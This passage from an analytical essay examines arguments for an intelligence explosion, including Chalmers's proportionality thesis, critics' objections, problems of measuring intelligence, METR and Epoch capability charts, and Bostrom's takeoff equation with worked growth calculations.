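Here Chalmers turns Good's reasoning into a proof by induction. Let AI₁ be the first AI+ and AI₀ its creator, whether a person or a machine. Let δ be the amount by which AI₁ exceeds AI₀ in intelligence, and call one system *significantly* more intelligent than another if it is ahead by at least δ. Each later system, AIₙ₊₁, is one that AIₙ creates and that is significantly more intelligent than AIₙ. Then:

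1. If there is AI+, there is an AI₁.
2. Whenever there is an AIₙ, there will be an AIₙ₊₁, absent defeaters.
3. If the sequence never stops, there will be AI++.

Line 1 is true by definition. Line 3 follows because, on a sensible scale, steps of at least δ eventually add up to any distance. Chalmers suggests treating δ as a ratio and superintelligence as a fixed multiple of human intelligence, such as 100 times. If each system is 10 per cent more intelligent than its maker, the 49th will exceed that multiple.

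Line 2 depends on the assumption that a significantly more intelligent designer can create a significantly more intelligent system than its predecessor could. By the same reasoning as in Good's argument, AIₙ can then create a system significantly more intelligent than itself. Chalmers calls this assumption the *proportionality thesis*, which states that increases in intelligence always bring proportionate increases in the capacity to design intelligent systems. He regards it as the most crucial assumption in the argument, because without it the steps could become smaller than δ.

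His example of how it could fail is a gain of 10 per cent that leads to a gain of only 5 per cent in the next generation, then 2.5 per cent, and so on. The product 1.10 × 1.05 × 1.025 × … approaches 1.214, so the machines never become more than about 21 per cent more intelligent than the people who started the process. The table, in which human intelligence is 1, compares this with steady gains and with a milder decline, in which each gain is 98 per cent of the one before.

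| Generation | Gain stays at 10% | Each gain is 98% of the last | Each gain is half the last |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.10 | 1.10 | 1.10 |
| 5 | 1.61 | 1.58 | 1.21 |
| 10 | 2.59 | 2.40 | 1.21 |
| 49 | 107 | 21 | 1.21 |
| 100 | 13,781 | 68 | 1.21 |
| Limit | none | 132 | 1.21 |

In the middle column the proportionality thesis is false and the gains shrink towards zero, but intelligence still passes 100 times the human level in generation 144. If each gain were 95 per cent of the last, intelligence would level off at only about seven times the human level. So the thesis is sufficient for an explosion but not necessary, and the outcome depends a good deal on how quickly returns diminish. With only ten generations of data, it would be hard to distinguish the middle column from steady growth.

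Chalmers doubted that proportionality would hold for every possible system and "all the way to infinity", and he offered a weaker version. The thesis only has to hold for some class of systems, as long as people can create an AI+ in that class and every system in it can create a better one of the same kind. It also only has to hold for one particular value of δ and for a limited number of steps, perhaps 100, as long as those steps are enough to reach superintelligence. This answers the objection that growth must stop somewhere, but it doesn't help if returns fall off within the first few steps.

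The induction also doesn't establish how long the steps will take. Chalmers supports "within decades" by arguing that AI+ systems will run on much faster hardware than the brain, so later steps will take less time than the first. If each step brings a 10 per cent gain, completing 49 steps in fifty years means about one a year. That pace would be hard to keep if each step requires new chips, but much easier if better software is enough.

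More intelligent systems might also not be better designers. *Self-Reference in Large Language Models* (2026) draws on Yudkowsky's distinction between getting better at tasks and getting better at improving. The induction needs the second kind at every step. Chalmers saw this difficulty and showed that the argument doesn't need a single measure of intelligence and also works for any other ability that amplifies itself, such as programming.

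Chalmers also noted that the process could begin below the human level. A less intelligent system that could improve itself, or design a better one, could start the same sequence and pass through AI and AI+. In 2010 he knew of no working example. His point now seems more relevant because AI systems contributed to AI research before they could match people in all areas, though people did the rest of the work.

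### Limits, takeoff and diminishing returns

Chalmers calls the ways amplification itself could fail "structural obstacles." He distinguishes them from defeaters, and from the possibility that some ability grows explosively without the abilities people care about growing too.

One obstacle would be an upper limit on intelligence at or just above the human level. Chalmers doubts that the brain is near the physical limits, and he thinks it would be surprising if evolution had recently run into any upper bound. In *Is Superintelligence Impossible?*, a debate with Dennett, he said that the hundred billion or so people who have lived occupy only a tiny corner of the space of possible minds. This makes it unlikely that the best possible mind is human. It is weaker evidence that better minds are easy to find, because most of the remaining space could contain worse minds.

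Another obstacle is what Chalmers calls failure of takeoff, in which better minds are possible but people are not quite intelligent enough to create one. He replies that people seem able to write programs that program, and to emulate a brain and then improve on it. Developers can now train one model on text that another has generated, so it has become a practical question whether this could lead to takeoff. *Large Language Models are Shannon Lossy Compressors Not Solomonoff Induction Estimators* (2026) argues that such training is not enough by itself, because the new model may drift away from its predecessor but nothing in the process makes the drift an improvement. Improvement also requires a way to tell better outputs from worse ones, such as a program that runs the code or a person who checks the proof. This doesn't conflict with Chalmers's induction, which covers systems that design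 their successors by any means available. But it does mean that a chain of models, each trained on the output of the last, need not be the kind of chain he describes.

Chalmers considers diminishing returns the most serious structural obstacle. He answers that a 10 per cent increase in intelligence would probably lead to breakthroughs that raise the next generation's intelligence by much more than 10 per cent. His one example is that the difference in design ability between Alan Turing and an average person was relatively small, but Turing designed a computer and the average person designed nothing of importance.

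Thorstad objects that this is a single observation from the beginning of computing, when the easy discoveries were still available. Sceptics can accept that returns were high then and still expect them to fall over a long series of improvements. He also objects that the example shifts between intelligence and design ability. Many of Turing's contemporaries may have been more intelligent than Turing without being able to design a computer. It is also unclear whether Turing's machines could design anything, or whether the gap between Turing and an average person was small. These criticisms succeed. The example makes it plausible that small differences in ability sometimes have large effects, but the thesis is about what happens at every step.

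Thorstad's use of scaling laws against proportionality is less convincing. Those laws describe how a given kind of model improves as developers add compute and data, whereas the proportionality thesis is about how much better a more intelligent designer's designs would be. Such a designer might find a kind of model that makes better use of the same resources. Finding out whether this happens often enough would require measuring research productivity, which Chalmers did not attempt.

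Chalmers also considered the objection that gradual improvement might get stuck on a local peak, where every small change makes a system worse. He replied that intelligence can vary in so many ways that a route upwards probably exists, and that a designer can jump to a distant part of the space of designs without going through the steps in between. He added that even if intelligence levels off, greater speed and numbers could achieve some of the same effects. He later imagined a being that could do in one second what hundreds of geniuses on the Manhattan Project did in five years, and thought it would be at least as far above people as people are above dogs. The argument from speed and numbers relies on the speed and population explosions, so it is subject to whatever limits apply to them.

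Chalmers concluded in 2010 that there is "at least a prima facie case" that several interesting abilities will explode unless defeaters prevent it. He thought a lack of motivation or active prevention was more likely to stop the process than any structural obstacle.

### The 2012 symposium

The *Journal of Consciousness Studies* published 26 commentaries on the paper. By Chalmers's count, about four endorsed the claim that an explosion was likely and about eleven more were sympathetic. Three were mildly sceptical and about seven rejected the idea outright. He found that only three of these seven engaged with his arguments in detail: the philosopher Selmer Bringsjord, the AI researcher Drew McDermott and the cultural theorist Arkady Plotnitsky.

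Many of the objections were to the equivalence premise. Plotnitsky argued that the brain, and the evolution that produced it, might be too complex to reproduce in the time allowed. Chalmers answered that this was why he had allowed centuries. The neuroscientist Susan Greenfield feared that AI would lack understanding, the cyberneticist Francis Heylighen that it would lack embodiment, and the psychiatrist Chris Nunn that it would lack culture. Chalmers replied that if intelligence requires these things, designers can build them in, or emulate a brain together with its body and surroundings. Igor Aleksander, an AI researcher, held that nobody could design a superhuman system without complete self-knowledge and a complete psychology. Chalmers pointed out that machine learning might bypass both. Developers now train very capable models without fully understanding how they work, which supports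 his point.

Bringsjord objected on the basis of computability theory, which sorts machines into classes. An ordinary computer cannot turn itself into a machine of a higher class, which could solve problems no ordinary computer can. If AI++ belongs to a higher class, ordinary AI can never create it. Chalmers replied that intelligence is not the same as computational class. Assuming people are ordinary computing systems, a mouse and Einstein belong to the same class, and there is no reason to think Einstein was near the top of it.

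McDermott attacked the premises that lead from AI to more intelligent systems. He argued that no method is extendible without limit, and that a series of ever smaller improvements converges. Chalmers answered that the extension premise needs only a small extension, after which more intelligent systems would find new methods. On convergence, he said that McDermott had overlooked δ, which sets a minimum size for each improvement. This reply is logically correct, but McDermott could still deny that improvements will stay that large.

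Two milder sceptics did not object to the premises. Hanson thought the conclusion too weak to be significant, because rising IQ scores and cultural progress would lead to AI++ anyway. Chalmers calculated that a gain of three IQ points per decade would add 90 points in 300 years, which might reach AI+ but would fall far short of AI++. The philosopher Jesse Prinz argued that people probably live in a simulation whose creators would destroy it before it produced a rival. Chalmers's conclusion would survive this objection because it is conditional on the absence of defeaters, and such destruction would be a defeater.

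Chalmers admitted to "a mild disappointment" that none of the commentators had focused on the proportionality thesis, since the success of his argument might depend largely on it. That is a little unfair to two of them. McDermott's converging series comes close to addressing the thesis, and Awret (2012), in *Introduction*, the guest editor's overview of the symposium, reports that Aleksander argued that increases in intelligence may bring diminishing returns in design ability. But nobody tried to establish how fast the returns would diminish.

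A teacher in an audience at Berkeley gave one of the responses that interested Chalmers most, pointing out that Good's argument seems to work equally well for teaching. A superteacher would be someone who surpasses every existing teacher at teaching. Training teachers is one kind of teaching, so a superteacher could train even better teachers, and there would "unquestionably" be a teaching explosion. Hardly anyone would expect this. Chalmers suggested that people may not know how to train a superteacher, and that a teacher who is 10 per cent better may not produce pupils who are 10 per cent better at teaching. The pupils' brains also limit what they can learn. AI need not have that limit, because its designers can change its structure and give it more hardware. The other two doubts do apply to AI, the first as failure of takeoff and the second as diminishing returns.

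## What is supposed to explode: measuring intelligence and linking abilities

In his argument, Chalmers treats intelligence as a quantity that a designer can raise by 10 per cent, and critics object that there may be no such quantity. People who do well on one kind of mental test tend to do well on others, and many psychologists attribute this to a common factor, general intelligence or *g*. Chalmers noted that other researchers doubt that *g* is real. Even if it is, it might not extend to machines, because their abilities need not be correlated as people's are; a pocket calculator, for example, is better than any person at arithmetic but can do nothing else.

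Even if everyone agreed on how to rank minds, a ranking wouldn't supply the numbers the argument needs. Suppose people score 2 on some scale and each machine scores 10 per cent more than its maker. The 49th machine is then at 107 times the human level. If every score is replaced with its base-2 logarithm, people score 1 and each generation adds the same 0.14 points, which is a shrinking percentage. The 49th machine is then at less than eight times the human level. The ranking hasn't changed, but the proportionality thesis is true on the first scale and false on the second.

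Chalmers conceded that almost any scale on which his argument works can be converted into one on which it fails. He answered that only scales that fit our intuitive sense of intelligence should count. That is reasonable, but our intuitions about how much more intelligent one mind is than another are vague. Lewis (2026) argues in *General capability* that no existing measure of AI has units of equal size. If one pupil gets 6 out of 10 in a maths test and another gets 4, the first is probably better at maths, but we wouldn't say 50 per cent better.

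Lewis compares two popular charts of AI progress. The research group Epoch AI combines many benchmarks into a single index, rather like an IQ score, which has risen in a fairly straight line. METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, estimates each system's "time horizon", the length of the tasks it can complete with a 50% success rate, measured by how long they take humans. This curves steeply upwards. Lewis thinks the two charts show essentially the same progress on different vertical axes. If capability were proportional to the time horizon, Anthropic's update from Claude Opus 4.5 to 4.6 would be a bigger advance than all previous progress in AI. The straight line is no more trustworthy, because the spacing of Epoch's scores depends on an assumed formula relating ability to test results.

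Lewis's objection rules out many statements about how much better one system is than another, but not statements about which is better or how many days or dollars a system needs to finish a given job. Good's claim that human intelligence would be left far behind can be put in those terms.

### Chalmers's version without intelligence

Chalmers also restated the argument without mentioning intelligence. He replaced it with two capacities: G, which amplifies itself, and H, which is something people care about. Two definitions link them:

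- G *strictly tracks* H if a system that leads another on G leads by at least as large a ratio on H. In symbols, H(a)/H(b) ≥ G(a)/G(b) whenever G(a) > G(b).
- G *loosely tracks* H if a high enough G guarantees any level of H, however high. For every y there is an x such that all systems with G above x have H above y.

Let G′ be the highest G that a system can give to something it creates. G is self-amplifying if people can create a system with more G than they have, and if G strictly tracks G′ in that system and its successors. G then explodes by the same induction, unless a defeater prevents it. If G also loosely tracks H, then H explodes too.

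Suppose G is programming ability, H is scientific ability, people score 1 on both, and each machine has 10 per cent more programming ability than its maker. How much scientific ability improves, if at all, depends on how the two abilities are related.

| Scientific ability H | H after 49 generations | Generations until H reaches 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Equal to G | 107 | 49 |
| Square root of G | 10 | 97 |
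| 1 + log₂ G | 7.7 | 720 |
| 5G/(4 + G), which levels off at 5 | 4.8 | never |

Loose tracking holds in the first three rows, so science eventually explodes in all of them. But 720 generations would be hard to fit into the decades that Chalmers allowed, so loose tracking is enough for his conclusion only if the timescale doesn't matter.

In the last row, programming ability explodes and scientific ability does not, which Chalmers calls a correlation obstacle. A brilliant programmer can write simulations and analyse data, but a biologist also has to wait for cells to grow and choose questions whose value may not be clear for years. People who are good at programming tend to be good at science partly because the same brain and education serve both, but developers can train a machine in one without the other.

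Chalmers had two replies. First, the link between G and H has to hold only within some type of system that people can build. Second, G doesn't have to track H itself, as long as it tracks the ability to *create* systems with H. His example is a great designer who may not be happy but might be able to design happy systems. Similarly, a machine with no talent for science might write the training program for one that has it. This is a good reply, but that machine would still need some way to tell good science from bad.

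The problem of scale also remains without the word "intelligence". Strict tracking compares ratios, so changing the scale can create or destroy it. For example, someone could take the series of machines described earlier, which never get more than 21 per cent beyond people, and relabel their scores 1.1, 1.21, 1.33 and so on. G would then amplify itself for ever on paper, but the machines would be no better at curing diseases. The important premise is therefore the link to H, and H has to be something that people can measure independently, such as the time needed to solve a given problem.

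### What observers would notice

The AI researcher Marcus Hutter agreed with nearly all of Chalmers's paper but thought it left unclear what an intelligence explosion would be like. In *Can Intelligence Explode?*, Hutter (2012) imagined a society of intelligent programs in a simulated world and considered what they and the people outside it would notice as computing power increased.

If the extra computing power speeds up the programs and their world equally, the inhabitants notice only that the world outside seems to slow down. If it goes into creating more inhabitants, each individual's intelligence stays bounded. The society as a whole might become more intelligent, as an ant colony seems more intelligent than an ant, but Hutter saw no clear evidence that larger groups make more intelligent decisions. If only the inhabitants speed up, they have more time to think about each observation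 and should decide better, perhaps up to some limit.

People outside the society could at first record events and replay them slowly, but they would fall further behind. Eventually the society might look like random noise to them, because perfectly compressed information is indistinguishable from noise. Hutter concluded that a speed explosion was inevitable in this scenario, but that there might be no intelligence explosion, or none that anyone could observe.

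This conclusion depends heavily on the programs doing little for anyone outside. But AI companies build systems to do work for customers, and people can check whether a drug works or a chip is faster without following the reasoning behind it. Hutter also thought an explosion was implausible if computing power stayed fixed, even with better algorithms, but he gave little argument. Recent work on a software intelligence explosion takes this scenario most seriously.

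Hutter also considered whether intelligence has an upper limit. He and Shane Legg had defined intelligence as the ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments. Their measure averages an agent's performance over all computable environments, gives simpler ones more weight, and runs from 0 to 1. A theoretical agent called AIXI gets the highest possible score, though no computer could run it. On this scale intelligence can't go to infinity, so at first sight it can't explode.

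Hutter used chess to show why that conclusion is hasty. Suppose a perfect player has intelligence I = 1 and programs approach this level by a certain date. On the scale 1/(1 − I), a program at 0.9 scores 10, one at 0.99 scores 100, and the score goes to infinity on that date. Hutter thought the original scale more natural for chess, so he did not count this as a real explosion. But he added that among agents close to the maximum, a tiny lead might decide who wins everything. He doubted that people are near the top of the scale, though he couldn't rule it out. If they are far below it, machines could become much more intelligent than people without exceeding 1.

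### Which conclusions survive a change of scale

Chess ratings are a real example. The Elo ratings of chess programs rose in a nearly straight line for decades. Elo ratings are logarithms of a more basic quantity, a player's strength, defined so that the ratio of two players' strengths gives the odds of one beating the other. Ord points out that the programs' progress was therefore linear in Elo and exponential in strength, and it is unclear which description is better.

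A change of scale can also turn faster-than-exponential growth into exponential or even linear growth. Suppose a score goes 2, 4, 16, 256, 65,536 in successive years, so that its growth rate rises steeply. The base-2 logarithms are 1, 2, 4, 8, 16, which is exponential growth, and taking logarithms again gives 0, 1, 2, 3, 4, which is linear. This is a problem for Cunningham and colleagues' definition of self-sustaining acceleration, which relies on a rising growth rate. The problem is small for algorithmic efficiency, because compute has natural units. Capability has no natural units, so whether it is "accelerating" can depend on the index used.

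Growth to infinity depends less on the choice of measure. If a score becomes infinite on some date, its logarithm becomes infinite on the same date. Ord calls two measures "similar" if each grows without bound whenever the other does, and the threshold for singular growth is the same for all similar measures.

Measures with a maximum behave differently from measures without one. Engineers often describe reliability by the average time between failures. As a system's success rate approaches 100 per cent, this time goes to infinity, although the system has only stopped making mistakes. Ord compares this to the infinity at the edge of a black hole in early equations, which physicists eventually recognised as a product of the coordinates they were using.

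METR's time horizon is a measure of this kind. An infinite horizon would mean perfect reliability at tasks like those in the benchmark, however long they were. The system might still lack creativity or the ability to learn from a few examples, and another system might solve much harder problems with less compute. Finite horizons also need careful interpretation. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that tasks that take people 30 minutes are hardly more difficult for AI than tasks that take 2 minutes. Raising a system's horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. A system improving at a steady rate would have seemed to speed up as its horizon rose from 2 minutes to 30.

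### Narrow and broad capabilities

Cunningham and colleagues put the correlation obstacle in economic terms. They separate *narrow* capabilities, which help to improve algorithms, from *broad* ones, which produce economic output but don't feed back into AI progress. AI's ability to improve AI could therefore grow faster and faster while its usefulness elsewhere grew slowly.

Their condition uses elasticities. An elasticity is the percentage change in one quantity caused by a 1 per cent change in another. Let E be the elasticity of the rate of algorithmic improvement with respect to algorithmic efficiency, counting every route round the feedback loop. Efficiency accelerates without outside help if E is above 1. Broad capabilities accelerate only if

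E + s > 1

where s describes how the effect of efficiency on broad capabilities changes as efficiency rises. If the effect is constant, s is zero and the two kinds of capability accelerate together. Suppose instead that E is 1.2 and that the effect weakens by 0.3 per cent for every 1 per cent rise in efficiency. The sum is 0.9, so the growth of broad capabilities slows down even as algorithms improve ever faster. Cunningham and colleagues think this could happen if practical work depends on data that better algorithms cannot replace.

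Narrow capability may itself consist of several abilities. Suppose training consists of two processes that use equal amounts of compute, and AI can improve only one of them. Even if that process eventually needs no compute, overall efficiency only doubles. Cunningham and colleagues expect such limits to produce "growth spurts" that stall unless AI also starts to improve the other parts.

They also describe how narrow progress could lead to broad progress. A system that is good only at improving algorithms might discover a way for models to learn from very few examples, or to keep learning while in use, and this would help with almost every task. As in Chalmers's second reply, the system would create a broad ability that it doesn't have itself.

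### Work that is easy to check and work that isn't

Cunningham and colleagues expect a narrow acceleration to come first where a computer can check the answer, as in software, games and mathematics. Post-training is also easiest on such problems. If abilities were closely linked, training on these problems would improve all other abilities.

*Where and What to Reward?* (2026) tested this by separately varying the prompts a model trained on and the source of its reward, which was either an automatic check or a reward model, a second network that scores the quality of answers. Mathematics and code improved almost regardless of the combination. Training on ordinary chat prompts with a reward model worked nearly as well as training on mathematics with automatic checks. Open-ended work needed a reward model, and with automatic checks alone the gains levelled off whatever the prompts. The models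 had at most eight billion parameters and gave single answers without extended reasoning, so the result may not hold for the largest systems. It suggests that getting better at checkable tasks will not automatically make a model better at open-ended ones, and that a substitute, such as a reward model, can help where no automatic check exists.

METR's latest tests included both coding and tasks that call for judgement. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, conclude that the abilities that matter for AI research are improving fast and becoming harder to measure. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), some abilities are still improving exponentially, but models remain weaker at tasks that call for judgement than at coding. When METR asked models to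 design new AI evaluations, its staff judged none of the results useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

A count of useful designs can stay at zero while the designs get steadily better, so this result provides little evidence about the trend. It does show that we can't simply class AI research as narrow and everything else as broad. AI research includes designing evaluations and choosing what to investigate, so weak judgement could slow the feedback loop itself, as well as limiting what the loop does for the rest of the economy.

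In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, the commentator Ramez Naam (2026) finds a similar gap in company data. Naam compares the length of task that benchmarks suggest AI can complete 80 per cent of the time with the length that OpenAI and Google report for their own internal work. The benchmark figure is 33 times OpenAI's and 41 times Google's. Naam obtained it by converting scores from Epoch's index into time horizons, so some of the gap may come from the conversion.

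If the gap stayed at thirty-three-fold, or about five doublings, and horizons doubled every four months, real work would lag the benchmarks by less than two years. A widening gap would be more serious. Naam argues that the gap is widening, because OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly between June and October 2026 than the benchmark trend implied. Four months of data from one company can't establish a trend, but if the gap keeps widening, benchmark curves will increasingly overstate how fast AI is getting better at research.

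## Bostrom's account: effort divided by difficulty

Chalmers asked whether superintelligence would follow human-level AI, and Bostrom (2014), in *Superintelligence*, asked how fast it would happen. In Chapter 4, he calls this transition the takeoff. It begins when a machine matches an ordinary adult who has the information and tools available in developed countries in 2014, and it ends at "strong superintelligence", a level vastly beyond the combined ability of everyone alive at that time.

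A slow takeoff lasts decades or centuries, which would give people time to try different responses, train experts and negotiate treaties. A moderate takeoff lasts months or years, so people could use existing institutions but would have no time to build new ones. A fast takeoff lasts minutes, hours or days, and the outcome would depend almost entirely on earlier preparations.

Bostrom admits that history has no example of so large a change happening so quickly. The Industrial Revolution took decades to centuries, and the Agricultural Revolution took longer still. He nevertheless argues that a slow takeoff is improbable, though he cannot exclude it, and concludes that a fast or moderate one "looks more likely". Those two categories cover takeoffs lasting from a few minutes to several years. If generally intelligent systems already exist, as Chen and colleagues hold, the takeoff has begun and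 has already lasted too long to be fast in Bostrom's sense.

### The equation

Bostrom expresses the speed of a takeoff as a fraction:

rate of change in intelligence = optimization power / recalcitrance

*Optimization power* is the design effort, weighted by quality, that goes into improving a system. *Recalcitrance* is how much of that effort a given improvement takes. If ten equally good researchers raise a system's score by five points a year, its recalcitrance is two researcher-years per point.

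Katja Grace (2014), in *Superintelligence 6*, a post for an online reading group on the book, calls this equation true by definition. Recalcitrance is effort divided by progress, so no observation could refute the equation, and it cannot be used to predict anything until someone specifies how effort and recalcitrance will change. The equation also makes effort and difficulty look more separate than they are. If doubling a team brings only 50 per cent more progress because its members duplicate each other's work, measured recalcitrance rises by a third, although the problem is no harder.

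Recalcitrance often rises as people use up the easy improvements, but it can also fall. Bostrom's example is a jigsaw puzzle, where the corners and edges are easy, the middle is hard, and the last pieces are easy again because there are few places left to put them. Bostrom considers how recalcitrance would change on each route to superintelligence.

| Route | Bostrom's view of its recalcitrance |
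|---|---|
| Nutrition and education | High, since most countries already have the biggest gains from nutrition and returns to education are diminishing |
| Drugs that improve thinking | May fall as neuroscience advances, then rise |
| Genetic selection | Falls with cheap testing, then rises; each generation also takes years to grow up |
| Brain implants | Very high at first; in the long run similar to AI, because the computer would do most of the thinking |
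| Networks and organisations | High; a vast effort improves humanity's total capacity by perhaps 2 per cent a year |
| Brain emulation | Falls sharply after the first human emulation, then rises |
| AI | Hard to predict, possibly very low |

The entry for brain emulation reflects a change in the kind of work needed. Making the first emulation requires new scanning technology and perhaps a large industrial plant. Once it exists, improving it is mostly a software problem, and programmers could experiment freely, for instance by adding neurons to one region. Later the easy gains would run out, and emulations or their supporters might win laws that restrict copying.

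For AI, Bostrom gives three reasons why recalcitrance might be low or might drop near the human level. The last missing insight could arrive when everything else is ready. In a system that combines specialised techniques with general reasoning, the general reasoning could improve unnoticed until it overtakes the specialised techniques. And people may misjudge progress because they think of a dull person and a genius as the two ends of the intelligence scale. Bostrom quotes Yudkowsky, who regards the "village idiot" and Einstein as "nearly indistinguishable points on the scale of minds-in-general". AI might improve slowly past the level of mice and chimpanzees, seeming stupid throughout, and then cross the whole human range in about a month.

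A participant in Grace's reading group pointed out that the second and third reasons show how observers could mistake low recalcitrance for high, but not that recalcitrance is low. The first reason does show that, but people could say the same of any unfinished project. In *Ethical Guidelines for A Superintelligence* (2014), a critical review of the book, the computer scientist Ernest Davis accepted that the gap between an ordinary person and Einstein is tiny compared with the gap between a mouse and a person, but denied that it must therefore be quick to cross. Exceptional minds are rare, so researchers know less about what makes them exceptional than about the abilities everyone shares.

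The evidence since then is mixed. In many fields, AI went from below a child's level to an expert's in a few years, as the Astral Codex Ten estimate assumed. This took much longer than a month but was short compared with the preceding decades of research, which is roughly the pattern Bostrom's scale would suggest.

### Overhangs

Even if better algorithms are hard to find, a system could improve by learning more or by running on more hardware. Bostrom calls unused resources of this kind an *overhang*.

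Bostrom's example of a content overhang is a system that reads with the understanding of a ten-year-old but at the speed of a computer. It might be roughly equal to an adult overall, because its speed makes up for how little it knows. A few weeks later it has read the entire Library of Congress and is at least weakly superintelligent, though its algorithms have not changed.

A hardware overhang exists if there is already enough computing power to run the new software in vast numbers or at great speed. Bostrom thought that buying more computers might increase the available computing power by several powers of ten, and that custom chips might add one or two more. The gain from buying computers depends on how much hardware the first system uses. A million dollars could buy thousands of times more hardware for a program that runs on one personal computer, but a program that already fills a supercomputer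 would be far more expensive to expand. He thought an overhang of existing algorithms was less likely, though he noted that neural networks might be an example, since researchers had shelved them until fast graphics chips made them practical to run.

In 2014 the same reading group questioned the content overhang, asking why a fast reader would reach human level without having already read most of the internet. Developers did train language models on enormous amounts of text long before the models could reason well, so that overhang was largely gone by the time AI approached the human level.

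Bostrom's idea of a hardware overhang has held up better. He had noted that takeoff could be slower if the first capable systems came from large projects with expensive computers, and they did. But a developer needs far more compute to train a model than to run one copy of it, which is why Chan and colleagues could calculate that one company's compute would sustain the equivalent of millions of top researchers.

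### The crossover

Bostrom divides optimization power into three parts: the work of the system itself, the work of the project building it, and whatever the project can use from the rest of the world. At first the system contributes little. As it approaches the human level, its promise attracts money and researchers, so the other two parts grow. The *crossover* is the point at which the system contributes more to its own improvement than everyone else combined. From then on, any increase in its ability brings a proportional increase in total optimization power. The crossover doesn't settle whether the project would also leave its rivals behind.

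Grace uses Google to show how far an ordinary organisation is from the crossover. Suppose Google makes its search engine 10 per cent faster to use. If its employees spend 0.5 per cent of their working time searching, they save 0.05 per cent of their time, and the next improvement arrives 1.0005 times as fast. Google would come close only if its products did nearly everything its employees do.

If many projects use good AI systems, the effort available from outside any one project also rises, so that project's system must contribute more to reach the crossover. Because Bostrom fixed his other milestones at 2014 levels, a system could in principle reach strong superintelligence before it reached the crossover.

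Adding up the three kinds of effort raises a more basic difficulty, because it implies that enough work by the system can replace any work by people. Cunningham and colleagues allow that it may not. If AI agents can do only some parts of research, perhaps because they lack good judgement about what to try, human labour becomes a bottleneck and further gains in capability add less and less. A system could then supply nearly all the effort, measured in hours or lines of code, and progress would still depend on the people doing the rest.

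### Bostrom's calculation

Bostrom works through two cases. In the first, recalcitrance stays at a constant value k and the system supplies all the effort, in an amount equal to its intelligence I. Then

dI/dt = I/k

and intelligence grows exponentially, doubling every 0.69k. If k is one year, it doubles about every eight months. Bostrom writes that the doubling time might be mere seconds in some scenarios, but he doesn't estimate k, and the equation gives no help with this.

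The second case is the well-known one. Before the crossover, people supply a constant effort c and the system's capacity doubles every 18 months. If constant effort produces exponential growth, each further gain must be getting easier, so recalcitrance must be falling as 1/I. This gives dI/dt = cI, where c is (ln 2)/18, or about 0.039 per month. At the crossover the system's own effort has also reached c, so the total has doubled. If recalcitrance goes on falling in the same way,

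dI/dt = (c + I)I

The solution, with t in months after the crossover, is

I = c × 2^(t/18) / (2 − 2^(t/18))

Capacity doubles after 7.5 months and is a thousand times higher just before month 18. At month 18 the denominator is zero and the curve reaches infinity.

The table shows what happens when recalcitrance or the system's contribution changes. In every row, outside effort stays at c, and capacity and recalcitrance start at the same values.

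| After the crossover | Capacity doubles after | Capacity is 1,000 times higher after |
|---|---|---|
| Recalcitrance keeps falling and the system contributes (Bostrom's case) | 7.5 months | 18 months |
| Recalcitrance keeps falling but the system contributes nothing | 18 months | 15 years |
| Recalcitrance stays constant and the system contributes | 10.5 months | 13 years |
| Recalcitrance rises with the square root of capacity | 13 months | 130 years |
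| Recalcitrance rises in proportion to capacity | 15 months | 2,100 years |

Feedback and falling recalcitrance together produce a thousandfold increase in a year and a half, but either one alone takes more than a decade, so neither is enough by itself to produce the explosion. The time to the first doubling is also a poor predictor of the time to a thousandfold increase. The first doubling takes only twice as long in the last row as in the first, while the thousandfold increase takes more than a thousand times as long.

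Bostrom says that the two cases are "intended for illustration only". He concludes from them that feedback after the crossover tends to speed up a takeoff. He also warns that growth would depart from the second curve as the system approached the physical limits of computing, if not sooner. He makes a slip in that warning by describing recalcitrance as constant, although it falls throughout that case.

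### Whether one-off gains are enough

Grace set out the chapter's argument in ten steps and did not find it convincing. She thought the most controversial step was the assumption that, if effort is high compared with recalcitrance before the crossover, either growth is already explosive or the crossover is near. Commenters in the group's discussion added that hardware and content overhangs can each happen only once, and that developers will probably have used them up before reaching the human level. Steady progress in hardware, they argued, helps all software projects, not just AI. In their view, the case for a fast takeoff therefore depends on an enormous increase in effort. Projects often attract more money and staff, but they don't grow until they rival the rest of the world in producing what they need.

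One reply was that a system's ability to use resources might jump. For example, a program would gain a great deal from a library once it could understand text, but nothing before then. The person who suggested this admitted that it only moves the problem, because the jump itself must be explained. A better reply is that an overhang needs to happen only once if it carries a system past the crossover. If capacity doubles every 18 months, a system with a hundredth of the capacity it needs would take about ten years to reach the crossover. A hundredfold increase in hardware would take it there as soon as the computers were running. What happens after that depends on recalcitrance, which a one-off gain doesn't change.

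Grace also checked whether extra funding speeds up technical progress, as the first phase of Bostrom's account requires. She chose renewable energy as the test case before looking at the data. Public funding for it in rich countries rose steeply around 1980, but she saw little connection between funding and the measures of progress, some of which were "shockingly straight". Brundage (2015), in *Taking superintelligence seriously*, a mostly favourable review of the book, treats this as a reason to doubt the link between effort and progress. But the test covers only one technology, and a participant in the discussion offered genome sequencing as a counterexample, where costs fell dramatically after a surge in funding. The test also concerns outside funding, so it has little bearing on what a system could do for itself after the crossover.

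### Whether recalcitrance would rise

Benthall (2015), in *Don't Fear the Reaper*, focuses on recalcitrance, the denominator. If recalcitrance rises in proportion to intelligence, the growth in effort and difficulty cancel out, and intelligence increases by roughly the same amount each year. Bostrom's book discusses rising recalcitrance, although Benthall writes that it does not. Bostrom argues that a takeoff could still be fast if recalcitrance rose moderately and effort grew quickly enough. *From Grind to Grasp* (2026) similarly argues that, for technology in general, each improvement can require more work while progress still accelerates in calendar time, because more contributors work in parallel and build on shared results.

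Benthall then argues that recalcitrance really would be high. Any intelligent system has to make predictions, and he models prediction with Bayes's rule, which combines what an agent believed beforehand (its prior) with new data. An agent could improve in four ways:

- It could calculate more accurately, but only until its calculations are perfect.
- It could calculate faster, but only up to the limit of its hardware.
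- It could start from a better prior, but it has no intelligent way to choose one except by learning from data.
- It could get better data, but for that it has to interact with the world.

Benthall infers that a system working only on its own code would soon run into limits and that progress would depend on hardware and data, which may become more expensive to find.

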